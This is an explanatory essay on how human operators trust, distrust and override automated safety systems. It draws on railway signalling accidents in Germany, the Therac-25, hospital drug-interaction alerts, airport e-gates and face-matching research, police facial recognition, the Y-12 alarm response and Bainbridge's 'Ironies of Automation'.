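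The first train stood at Dieburg's red entry signal for about 21 minutes. Its driver should have called the signaller within five minutes but did not. A call would have revealed the missing number. The investigators noted that the rule is largely optional.

At 03:11, the Dieburg signaller saw a red section with no train number in it and assumed that the axle counter was at fault.

The rules for this situation are meant to prove that the section is empty. The signaller orders the next train to drive through it on sight, slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle. The train then stops at the entry signal, and the signaller confirms its number and location before watching its tail go by. If the same train that entered the section comes out, nothing else can be in it. At 03:26, however, the signaller cleared the entry signal before the second train had reached it. The first train, which had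 been waiting there, drove through the station. The signaller mistook it for the second, saw its tail and concluded that the section was empty.

The signaller had several reasons for doubt. The train had come through too soon and too fast for one driving on sight. At 03:31, a timeout warning for the red section clearly indicated that a real train had passed. Signallers at Dieburg often saw such warnings because of the line's layout, and he may have ignored this one out of habit. The driver of the second train correctly gave his position when asked at 03:32 and 03:35, but the signaller kept trying to persuade him that he was somewhere else. The signaller reset the axle counter at 03:34.

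The section now showed as clear even though the second train was standing in it. At about 04:04, the third train entered on a normal green signal and hit the second train. The third train's driver died, and the second train's driver had minor injuries.

### Trust in the wrong display

The signaller distrusted the interlocking when it was right and trusted the number display when it was wrong, so his trust in the equipment was neither too high nor too low overall. Training him to trust machines more might have made him more confident in the numbers, and training him to trust them less might have made him more confident that the counter had failed. He needed to judge how far to trust each device separately, which Lee and See call specificity.

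The layout of the desk made this harder. Computer-based interlockings show train numbers among the secure indications on the same monitors, and the investigators thought the signaller was not fully aware of the difference. At Dieburg, the signaller's justified trust in the interlocking may have spread to the train numbers, much as distrust of one alarm had spread to another in San Pedro Bay.

The train numbers were also easier to reason from because they identified each train and gave its location, whereas a red section shows only that more axles have entered than left. Relying on the numbers was a case of automation bias, and it led the signaller to wrongly distrust the interlocking.

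The controller's check could not correct his mistake because it depended on the same display. He saw the tail of a real train but relied on the displayed numbers to identify it. The driver was an independent source, but the rules contained no procedure for a disagreement between a driver and a display. The investigators wanted another decision-maker to settle such conflicts while operations were halted. They also concluded that nobody should intervene in secure equipment based only on a display that is not secure. A driver can be wrong about his position at night, but the disagreement was a reason to leave the section red, and waiting would only have caused a delay.

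### A refusal without a reason at Bad Aibling

On 9 February 2016, two regional trains collided head-on on the single track between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor in Bavaria. Twelve people died, one of them two months later. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, the German name of the same investigating authority, published the official account, *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018).

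One signaller at Bad Aibling controlled both that station and Kolbermoor. The timetable had the westbound train wait at Kolbermoor until 06:45 for the eastbound train to pass. The signaller set the westbound train's route out of Kolbermoor far too early, probably at about 06:29, and then forgot he had done so. When he tried to set the eastbound train's route out of Bad Aibling, the signal stayed red, because the interlocking does not allow routes in both directions on a single track at once.

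The controller took the refusal for a fault in the equipment that controls the line between the stations. A light on his panel showed that a signal partway along the line was locked, which would also happen if the equipment had failed to release after an earlier train. But the signals for the two directions always lock together, so the light did not show which way the line was set. He pressed the release key together with the key for the eastbound signal, and nothing happened. If he had used the key for the westbound signal, the lock would have released and the westbound train's exit signal would have gone back to red.

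He then tested whether the line was empty, using a method that the rules did not allow while the signals were locked. The line was empty because the westbound train was still standing at Kolbermoor, but the test could not show that this train already had permission to leave.

At 06:43, the signaller switched on the substitute signal at Bad Aibling, and at 06:45 a second one partway along the line. The westbound train left Kolbermoor on its green signal at 06:45:02. The signaller had been waiting for its driver to phone to confirm he had stopped, as drivers customarily did there when two trains were due to pass, but a driver with a green signal had no reason to call. At 06:46:20, the signaller realised his mistake and made an emergency call, but he chose a button that reached track workers and neighbouring signallers instead of the train drivers. The trains collided 36 seconds later. The investigators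 calculated that a call to the drivers would have prevented the collision.

The signaller had been playing a game on his phone, and the criminal trial concentrated on that. In *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, a review of the investigators' recommendations, the railway engineer Pachl (2019) accepts that the signaller was distracted but does not think distraction alone explains the accident. The investigators could not determine whether the signaller would have forgotten the westbound route without the phone.

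A history of false refusals doesn't explain why the signaller at Bad Aibling used the substitute signal either. The signal box's fault book showed nothing unusual for the previous 11 months. Signallers there had used the substitute signal only ten times in the three months before the accident, and only twice on this stretch, both times because of a stranded train. By contrast, the Therac-25 radiation machine, described below, stopped so often that operators learned to restart it without thinking.

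The panel gave the signaller little help in finding the cause. On the neighbouring stretch towards Heufeld, the whole line lit up yellow when a signaller cleared a train onto it. On the stretch to Kolbermoor, it stayed dark. A standard installation would also have had lights showing the permitted direction and required the signaller to change that direction by hand. Under a 1984 instruction, the railway was to add this equipment to older signal boxes as funds allowed, but Bad Aibling still did not have it more than 30 years later. The clearest sign of the westbound route was at the top right of the panel, while the signaller was working at the middle left.

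The rulebook had a gap at the same point, since it told signallers what to do about each kind of fault but not how to tell whether there was one. Pachl contrasts this with the Swiss rules, under which a signaller whose signal will not clear must first assume that someone has omitted a step or that traffic is the reason. The signaller may treat it as a fault only after ruling these out. DB Netz, which ran the German network, adopted the same wording in 2018.

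### Driving on sight

The signaller's second mistake was to let the eastbound train run at normal speed. Because he had not been able to release the supposedly faulty equipment, the rules required him to order the driver to drive on sight. He did not give that order, and the substitute signal did not itself require driving on sight. According to the investigators, only Germany and Austria let signallers use such a signal freely without requiring low speed or driving on sight. Pachl reports that foreign experts were surprised that a railway with so many elaborate protections let one person bypass all of them with a single action, recorded only by a counter.

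In 2018, DB Netz required the first train admitted under a special order, such as a substitute signal, to always drive on sight. This rule, too, came from Switzerland.

On 10 February 2024, a safety system helped to prevent a collision. *Trouble due to operational error Bruchköbel station* (2025) describes how a defective feeder at Nidderau station, near Frankfurt, turned an empty track section red and switched two signals to stop. The train-number system there moves a number forward when a signal returns to red, since this normally means that a train has passed. The number of a freight train still outside the station therefore jumped into the station. An error number also appeared, which required the signaller to find out where the train was. Instead, he replaced the error number with the freight train's number and concluded that the train was in the section with the fault.

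The Nidderau signaller had confused the two red sections, taking the fault in the station for the train and the train on the line from Bruchköbel for a fault. When his colleague in Bruchköbel asked whether the freight train had arrived, he said it had, though he had not seen it pass. At 09:05, the Bruchköbel signaller used the substitute signal to send an intercity express into the occupied section, with a written order to drive on sight. The Nidderau signaller then noticed his mistake and sent an emergency stop call, and the express stopped in time.

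The investigators credit the order with making it possible to avoid a collision. The emergency call also helped, and the driver might not have seen the freight train without it. But a slow train gives everyone more time to discover an error, and at Bad Aibling the signaller discovered his with only 36 seconds left.

*Train collision Meinersen station* (2025) describes a collision near Leiferde in Lower Saxony on 17 November 2022. A freight train had stopped after losing contact with the system that continuously controlled its speed. Before letting it continue, the signaller had to check that the track was clear as far as the next main signal. She may have looked only at the section directly ahead, which was green. Two more sections, red because of trains ahead, were on the neighbouring monitor. She authorised the driver to continue at up to 40 km/h for 2,000 metres. He drove 10 km/h over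 that limit and hit a stationary freight train, causing about €4 million of damage and suffering minor injuries.

The 2018 rule did not apply because the rulebook did not class this type of instruction as a special order. A 40 km/h limit is a weaker protection than driving on sight, since at that speed a driver in the dark may not see a train in time to stop. A collision at 50 km/h would also do more damage than one at 40, because the train carries 56% more kinetic energy. In September 2023, the Federal Railway Authority ordered DB Netz to extend the rule to this type of instruction.

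At Dieburg, only the second train had orders to drive on sight. The reset restored normal signalling, so the third train ran at normal speed into a section that showed as clear only because of the signaller's mistake. The investigators recommended that the first train after such an intervention drive on sight even if it has a green signal. They also pointed to a "preparatory" reset that some other railways use, which keeps the section red until a train has run through it and the counter has counted it in and out correctly.

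### Halts that operators learn to clear

When refusals are frequent and easy to clear, clearing them can become routine. The best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). When the machine detected certain problems, it paused, displayed a short code and let the operator resume by pressing a single key. After five pauses, it required a full restart. One therapist reported about 40 malfunctions on some days, nearly all of them harmless to patients.

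In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and showed that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as was normal practice, and the machine stopped again in the same way. The operator made five attempts in all before the machine required a restart. The patient had in fact received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

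The operator had little reason to suspect this, because the display showed the wrong dose. Unlike a railway interlocking, the Therac-25 was not fail-safe. Its designers had relied on software for protection that an earlier model provided with independent hardware. The pause was the only sign of trouble, and the error codes did not explain it. The operator could have learned more by examining the patient than by pressing the key again, but the design made it much easier to resume treatment.

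In process plants, operators also bypass interlocks for understandable reasons. In August 2008, a vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that during start-up, staff had overridden an interlock that kept chemical residue out of the vessel until it held clean solvent at a safe temperature. Operators bypassed the interlock at start-up because long-standing heater problems meant they could not otherwise get the unit running. Managers could have removed much of the reason for the bypass by fixing the heater.

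People also often defeat safety devices on ordinary machinery. A 2006 survey for Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. A guard that slows down every job gives people a reason to defeat it, and control-room operators probably have similar reasons to bypass safety systems.

Even short bypasses can remove most of an interlock's benefit. Take an interlock that fails to act on one demand in 1,000. If operators bypass it for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, the chance that it will not act when needed becomes

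0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011,

which is 11 times as high. This assumes that dangerous conditions are equally likely at any time. If operators bypass the interlock mostly during start-up, when conditions are least stable, the real figure will be worse.

### When waiting does harm

A designer could try to prevent all this by allowing no override. On a railway, stopping is usually safe, so this would mainly cause delay. But in a hospital, a patient may need the treatment the system has blocked.

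Hospitals have good reason to want strong blocks, because software that warns prescribers about dangerous drug combinations often produces so many warnings that they stop paying attention. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) notes that this may lead clinicians to override important alerts along with trivial ones.

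Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly absolute block in a randomised trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The block applied to orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can make warfarin cause serious bleeding. They assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or to usual practice. An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By this measure, 57% of alerts succeeded in the group with the block and 14% in the other group.

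The block therefore changed behaviour far more than the usual practice did. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, describes these delays as clinically important. Almost all the other studies in the review reported that alerts improved prescribing, so the trial is not evidence against alerts in general. It also doesn't show that the block did more harm than good, since the block may have prevented bleeding in patients who can't be identified.

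The success measure has a similar limitation. The trial counted it as a success when a clinician did not reorder the drug, whether the clinician had avoided a dangerous combination or given up on a treatment the patient needed.

### What each way past a refusal costs

A simple calculation shows how the three designs compare on a railway. Take refusals that the signaller has judged to be faults, and count the delay from waiting for a repair as 1. Suppose that a collision costs 10,000, and that driving on sight costs 0.1 each time and prevents 19 collisions in 20. If a share *p* of these refusals is really due to a train, the average cost per refusal is:

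- 1 − *p* with an absolute block, because every false refusal causes the full delay
- 10,000 × *p* with a free override, because every mistaken judgement causes a collision
- 0.1 + 500 × *p* with an override that requires driving on sight

| Refusals due to a real train | Absolute block | Free override | Override on sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 100 | 5.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.6 |
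| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With these invented figures, the override on sight gives the smallest loss when between about one refusal in 95,000 and one in 560 is due to a real train. An absolute block is better when real trains cause a larger share of refusals than that, and a free override is better when they cause a smaller share. The free override is the riskiest choice if the designer's estimate is wrong, because its loss rises from 0.01 to 100 across the table, while the loss from the override on sight rises from 0.1 to 5.1.

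The figures for an absolute block are probably too favourable. They leave out the harm from waiting, as in the drug trial, and they depend on staff accepting the delay. The Bayer operators did not accept it, and a block that people informally bypass is in effect an unrestricted override that nobody records.

Driving on sight reduces capacity, and some in the industry have complained that such precautions restrict traffic too much when equipment fails. Pachl replies that if precautions meant for rare failures noticeably affect punctuality, the problem is that failures are too frequent. Driving on sight also depends on drivers taking it seriously. A driver who has often driven on sight without meeting an obstacle may begin to go faster, for the same reason that people stop answering alarms that are nearly always false.

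Designers can also restrict an override without removing it. After Bad Aibling, the investigators suggested a technical lock on the substitute signal whenever an oncoming train already has a route. The lock would have prevented the accident and left the override available for real equipment failures. It would not have helped at Bruchköbel, where the train ahead was travelling in the same direction.

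Better maintenance reduces the total cost of all three designs, but it can also change which is best. If engineers eliminate nine faults in ten, the number of lost trains stays the same, so the share of refusals caused by a real train rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. With the figures above, the best design changes from an override on sight to an absolute block, and each use of the free override becomes ten times as dangerous.

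## How do security and border staff treat automated decisions about who may enter?

An electronic passport gate refuses people much as a railway interlocking refuses trains, staying shut unless its software accepts the traveller. An officer deals with the people it turns away and can override the gate by letting them in. The officer can compare the person with the passport directly, whereas a signaller has to infer from coloured lights whether a train is there. However, people are bad at comparing faces they do not know, so the officer's check is less reliable than it seems.

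### How a gate decides

At an automated border gate, a reader extracts the photograph stored in the traveller's passport and a camera photographs the traveller's face. Face-recognition software then turns each picture into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the two lists are, as Carragher and Hancock (2022) explain in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. If the similarity score passes a set threshold, the gate opens. A badge reader at an office or a power station may only check whether the card is on a list, so it cannot identify the person holding the card.

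Raising the threshold for a face match admits fewer impostors but turns away more genuine travellers. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. According to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), modern algorithms given good photographs can keep wrong rejections below 1% while wrongly accepting fewer than one mismatched pair in a million.

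Impostors are so rare that most refusals based on the face are wrong, whether a gate wrongly rejects 5% or 1% of genuine travellers. If one traveller in 10,000 used someone else's passport, a gate that only just met the Frontex limits would refuse nearly all of the ten impostors among 100,000 travellers, along with about 5,000 genuine people, so only one refusal in 500 would be correct. Cutting wrong rejections to 1% would raise that to one in 100. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* that a 2% error rate at Heathrow, which handled over 235,000 international passengers a day in July 2023, would lead to about 4,700 misidentifications daily. If impostors are this rare, nearly all of those misidentified would be genuine travellers refused by the gate.

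Gates also turn people away for reasons unrelated to the camera. The UK government's guidance, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated in November 2026, lists doubts about a traveller's document, nationality or eligibility to enter, and problems with digital permission to travel. An officer who assumed that every refusal was a camera error would wrongly admit some of these people.

In 2023, Britain's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) looked at the staff behind the gates at Heathrow, Luton and Stansted airports. Its report, *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*, covers the roving officer, the referrals officer and the monitoring officer. The referrals officer sees the people the gates refuse, nearly all of whom are genuine travellers. The monitoring officer watches for gate errors, including impostors let through, and has even less to find. In the example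 above, a gate that accepts 0.1% of impostors would admit one impostor for every ten million travellers, and only 7.3 million passed through Heathrow that month.

### Comparing faces without help

In tests with good pictures of unfamiliar faces, error rates of 10% to 20% are common, and they exceed 30% when the pictures vary as much as they do in practice. Matching strangers may look easy because people can recognise friends in poor photographs. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual scores ranged from 57% to 95%. Border guards also struggle with morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the document. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* describes research in which guards who could compare the passport picture with a trusted photograph were right 64.7% of the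 time, and face comparison experts were right 72.6% of the time.

Impostors are harder to catch when they are rare, and at a border far fewer than one traveller in ten is an impostor. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched face pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was.

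### What a verdict on the screen does

An officer usually knows what the machine decided. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how this affects judgement. They asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to rate 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or another human. Each pair carried each label for half of these volunteers, so the labels were right only half the time.

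Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of mismatched face pairs labelled "same" and 17% of those labelled "different", compared with 19% when pairs had no label. They also recognised more true matches when the label said "same" (72%) than when it said "different" (66%). Their ability to tell matching from mismatched pairs did not measurably change, and overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%. The labels changed how alike two faces needed to look before a volunteer would call them the same person. Labels from a computer and from a human had equal influence, although 18% of volunteers said they did not trust other people to identify someone and 8% said they did not trust computers to do so.

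Howard and colleagues call this a cognitive bias, but when a reliable system labels two pictures as different people, a sensible person should demand a closer resemblance before disagreeing. The labels in this experiment were worthless only because the researchers had assigned them without regard to the truth, and the volunteers could not have known that. If the system had been accurate, the volunteers' shift would have been too small.

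Carragher and Hancock tested this with more accurate verdicts. In five online experiments, participants judged 84 pairs of pictures alone and then 84 more, when some of them also saw a verdict such as "Computer says: same". The verdicts were based on a real algorithm, but it made no errors on these pictures, so the researchers reversed some of its answers. They usually chose the pairs closest to its threshold, but in one experiment they chose the pairs that people found easiest or hardest. The table shows the share of correct answers when the researchers told participants how accurate the system was.

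| What the system gave | System alone | People alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 98% | 75% | 83% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 98% | 76% | 87% |
| Verdict | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Verdict | 55% | 74% | 74% |
| Verdict, wrong on pairs people find easy | 90% | 75% | 83% |
| Verdict, wrong on pairs people find hard | 90% | 77% | 83% |

Help from an accurate system improved people's answers by seven to ten points, but they would have done even better by accepting every verdict. In the first row, the system made two mistakes in 84 pairs and its users made about 14, so on average they overruled at least 12 correct verdicts. On the pairs the system got wrong, people did worse with its help than without it, even on pairs that almost everyone could judge correctly alone.

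The very inaccurate system did no harm, even in a further experiment where participants did not know how accurate it was. They must have sensed from the faces that many of its decisions were wrong. This is somewhat reassuring about badly faulty gates, but a gate that is right 98% of the time makes too few errors for its users to learn from.

Overruling a face-matching system makes sense only when the person is more likely than the system to be right about that pair of faces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Each person judged whether the faces matched, saw the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 65% to 79%. Even when people said they were "definitely" sure of their first answer, they were right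 only 74% of the time, so their confidence was hardly ever a good reason to overrule the system.

People used their confidence in their first answer to decide whether to accept the system's answer. When their first answer was a guess, they switched to the system's answer in 30% of cases if it was right and 33% if it was wrong. When they were "definitely" sure, they switched in about 7% of cases either way. They seem to have had little sense of when the system was wrong. When people had only two seconds to look, they switched more often and the system helped them most. Hua and colleagues did not find that haste made people accept more of the system's errors, but each person saw only two errors at each speed.

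Skitka's students, by contrast, followed most of a monitor's wrong directives, but they had to check a gauge to form their own opinion. In a face-matching task, people can see both faces, so they always have an opinion, and they tend to keep it. An officer who looks at the traveller before reading the screen is therefore likely to trust the gate too little, while one who reads only the screen will accept whatever result it shows.

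### Rare impostors and similarity scores

Mueller and colleagues made their test more like a border by mismatching only one pair of faces in ten and choosing faces to reflect London's ethnic mix. Participants, all from London, used a real algorithm that they knew had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. It made no errors on the 160 pairs, and no participant did as well. Seeing its similarity score helped people tell matching pairs from mismatched ones about as much as seeing only its decision.

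But the two displays affected which mistakes people made. Those who saw only verdicts soon became more inclined to answer "match", which made them more likely to miss an impostor. Those who saw scores shifted less in this direction, and they changed their minds less when a score was close to the threshold. Showing scores therefore seems better for border officers, for whom missing an impostor is the more serious mistake, although Carragher and Hancock found no reliable gain in accuracy from adding scores.

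Telling people how accurate a system is may only make them more or less sceptical in general. Kokje and colleagues gave 94 students verdicts from software that was right about 93% of the time, describing it as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Students' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three descriptions. Those who believed the software was 70% accurate followed fewer wrong verdicts but also fewer correct ones.

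Evidence on trust is mixed. Kokje and colleagues report that in a 2024 experiment, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people more inclined to trust automation gained more from its help. Mueller and colleagues found no link between people's scores on a questionnaire about trust in AI and how much they benefited from the algorithm's advice.

### Checking the people the system accepts

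The false matches that a monitoring officer has to notice tend to involve people who look alike. Edakoth and colleagues took pairs of different people whom commercial algorithms had scored as most alike and showed them to 801 untrained reviewers, without telling them the algorithms' scores or verdicts. At the loosest settings, which allowed between one false match in 1,000 comparisons and one in 10,000, reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs. At the strictest settings, which allowed between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they wrongly accepted 21%. A strict threshold removes the mistakes that people would easily spot and leaves the close lookalikes.

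Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings add risk where security matters most. However, strict settings still let fewer impostors through in total, even though reviewers miss a larger share of those the system accepts. In a million impostor attempts, a system with a false match rate of one in 1,000 would accept 1,000, and reviewers who performed as they did in this study would miss about 90 of them. With a rate of one in 100,000, the system would accept ten and the reviewers would miss about two.

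Reviewers also rejected a third of the matching pairs. The researchers had chosen the least similar matches, and nine of every 12 pairs were mismatched, which may have made people suspicious. Even so, a monitoring officer who challenged close to a third of accepted travellers would bring the gates to a standstill and catch hardly anyone. Reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of similar accuracy. An airport that compared only the algorithms' own error rates would miss this difference.

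Asking for the person's opinion before revealing the machine's may make better use of both. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, reanalysed judgements of 84 pairs of faces by 73 people, including 27 professional forensic face examiners. They averaged each person's rating with an algorithm's score. The average was better than either alone when the two were about equally accurate, and usually worse than the algorithm when the person was much less accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, averaging could still help when the person scored about 0.09 below the algorithm, such as 0.855 against 0.947.

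The best policy was to average the person's judgment with the algorithm's when the two were close enough in accuracy, and otherwise to use the algorithm alone. To apply this policy, a border agency would have to test every officer and might have to tell some of them that their opinion no longer counted. Officers would also need a way to report an obvious failure, such as the gate comparing the wrong person's face.

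### Who has been missing from the experiments

There is very little research on the people who work at access-control desks. Most experiments that showed participants a system's verdict used students or members of the public. Mueller and colleagues say that a study with police officers and Border Force staff is needed, and Hua and colleagues want to test people with professional experience. Recent work with professionals doesn't show how they respond to a system's verdict, because the border guards in the research described by the University of Reading judged photographs without one, and the forensic examiners whose ratings Phillips and colleagues used never saw the algorithm's scores.

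Carragher and Hancock describe an older study that tested professionals with a working system. Passport officers who used face recognition daily had to find a person among the eight candidates the system suggested, or decide that the person was not there. Both the officers and students made mistakes on more than half of the searches. Facial examiners do reliably better than novices, according to Mueller and colleagues, but an airport cannot station an examiner at every row of gates.

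None of these experiments recreates the referrals desk, where officers deal with people the machine has refused, usually wrongly. Howard and colleagues suggest that these officers may come to habitually explain away and overrule refusals, much like the cry-wolf effect in other control rooms. Their volunteers still accepted 17% of mismatched pairs labelled "different". If referrals officers did the same, they would let in about one in six of the impostors the gates had caught. Officers can also question the traveller and examine the passport, so the real figure may be much lower, but none of these studies measured it.

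### Watch lists on London's streets

Police in London use face recognition to look for people on a watch list, not to control entry. Cameras compare passers-by with the list, and the system flags any match that is close enough. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether colleagues on the street should stop the person.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). The system produced 42 matches. Operators dismissed 16 as not credible and sent officers after the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 people stopped showed that the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

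Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to treat a match as a reason to stop someone. The numbers only partly support this, since the operators rejected 38% of the matches. This raised the share known to be correct from eight in 42 (19%) to eight in 22 (36%), assuming the dismissed matches were wrong, which nobody checked. *"Assisted" facial recognition and the reinvention of suspicion and discretion in digital policing* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2021) draws on the London trials and similar ones in South Wales. It argues that officers' discretion shapes what the technology does, and that the technology shapes whom officers find suspicious.

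Police may also stop people on weak evidence because of how they weigh the two possible mistakes. If 19% of matches are correct, a stop is the better choice whenever missing a wanted person is more than about four times as bad as stopping an innocent one, and an officer could easily believe it is. But a wrong stop mostly harms the innocent person, so an operator who considers only the consequences for the police will intervene too often.

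False alerts are now much rarer. In The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's lead for the technology says that it scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and gave ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The watch list holds about 17,000 people. If the system compared every face with a list of that size, it made about 50 billion comparisons, and a false match rate of one in a million would have produced about 50,000 false alerts. The threshold must therefore be far stricter than any that Edakoth and colleagues tested, and they expected people to find the remaining false matches even harder to detect. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* (January 2026) reports police figures that fit that expectation,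 but they cover only eight false identifications, four of which led officers to check the person.

The police are also moving facial-recognition monitoring from vans to something closer to a control room. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that officers will monitor cameras on lampposts remotely. A six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, led to more than 170 arrests and one false alert. An operator who accepted every alert in Croydon would almost never have been wrong, whereas one who did so in the trials would usually have been wrong.

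Operators are now tempted to accept alerts without much thought, and they get almost no practice at recognising false ones. Training could supply that practice, but an audit by the data protection regulator found that the police did not refresh training for live facial recognition or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* (2026).

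### The alarm desk at Y-12

Guards at fenced sites work with sensors that wind and animals can set off, and real intruders are extremely rare. In July 2012, three protesters reached the outer wall of a building that stores highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The US Department of Energy's inspector general examined the guards' response in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12 National Security Complex* (2012).

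The report criticised "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms" at Y-12. Guards inside the building heard noises and put them down to maintenance work. The cameras that could have let the alarm desk check this quickly were out of order, and managers had relied on sending patrols to investigate alarms instead of getting the equipment repaired promptly. The pipeline controllers in San Pedro Bay were misled by a similarly routine explanation when they blamed water in the line.

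Working cameras let guards check every alarm even when they distrust them all. As an invented example, suppose a site has 100 alarms a day and one real intrusion in ten years. Only about one alarm in 365,000 is real, so guards will come to believe that every alarm is harmless. If checking a camera takes ten seconds, checking all the alarms takes about 17 minutes a day. If a patrol has to visit each location and takes ten minutes each time, the same checks take nearly 17 hours, so guards without cameras are under pressure to guess.

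In a 2015 report on Y-12's replacement security system, the inspector general found that false and nuisance alarms had increased. If the alarms in the example tripled, one guard could still check them all by camera in 50 minutes a day. Checking them by patrol would take 50 hours a day, so losing a few cameras would leave most alarms unchecked.

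## How does trust change when operators become supervisors?

When computers took over the controls in industrial plants, operators could work faster but saw only what the system showed them. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who think operators unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automatic controls and take over when these fail, and people who no longer run the process by hand are poorly prepared to do either.

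### What the job loses

Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automatic controller for years may handle the plant like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy adjustment. Operators usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, when the plant is hardest to control.

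Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Paul Morgan, a former marine engineer, describes the same loss on ships in *Smarter Ships* (2026). Engineers who kept watch in the engine room learned to notice a change in a pump's vibration or the faint smell of overheating insulation. Many engine rooms now run without anyone present, and the engineers respond to alarms instead. Morgan writes from experience and gives no measurements, but the example shows how automation can remove an independent check, since an engineer in the room could smell burning even if the temperature sensor was wrong.

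Supervisors also lose their up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing, so they started work knowing what was likely to happen next and what they might need to do. A supervisor who has to step in suddenly hasn't had that preparation.

Ron McLeod, a retired human factors specialist who worked for Shell, ran into this problem with a self-driving car he bought in 2022. In an interview with Knowable Magazine, which El Financiero published in Spanish, he describes a motorway near his home where the limit drops from 70 to 40 miles an hour at a sharp bend. McLeod knows the bend is coming but doesn't know whether the car has detected it, so he has to keep deciding whether to intervene. Yet the car is so reliable that he has little to keep his mind on the road. The experience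 led him to write *Transitioning to Autonomy*, a book on supervisory control published in February 2026.

Automatic control can hide evidence of a fault. If a tank starts to leak, a controller may open the inlet valve a little further and hold the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. Someone filling the tank by hand would have noticed that it was taking more and more liquid.

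### What the job adds

Supervisors spend long periods monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect abnormal conditions, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

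Supervisors also become responsible for decisions they can't check. A company installs a computer because it can weigh more variables faster than a person, so the operator can't repeat its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve the computer's decision. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, which overstates the problem for decisions that are hard to make but easy to check. A signaller may be unable to work out the best order for 20 trains but still see at once that the computer has sent an express behind a slow freight train.

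The resulting job is boring and carries a lot of responsibility. Bainbridge knew of a plant whose operators would turn off the automatic control at night and run the process by hand unless a manager was there. Bainbridge explained this by the importance of skill, though it looks like distrust of the automation. Operators who can run the plant know they could take over if necessary, and their skill gives them standing among their colleagues.

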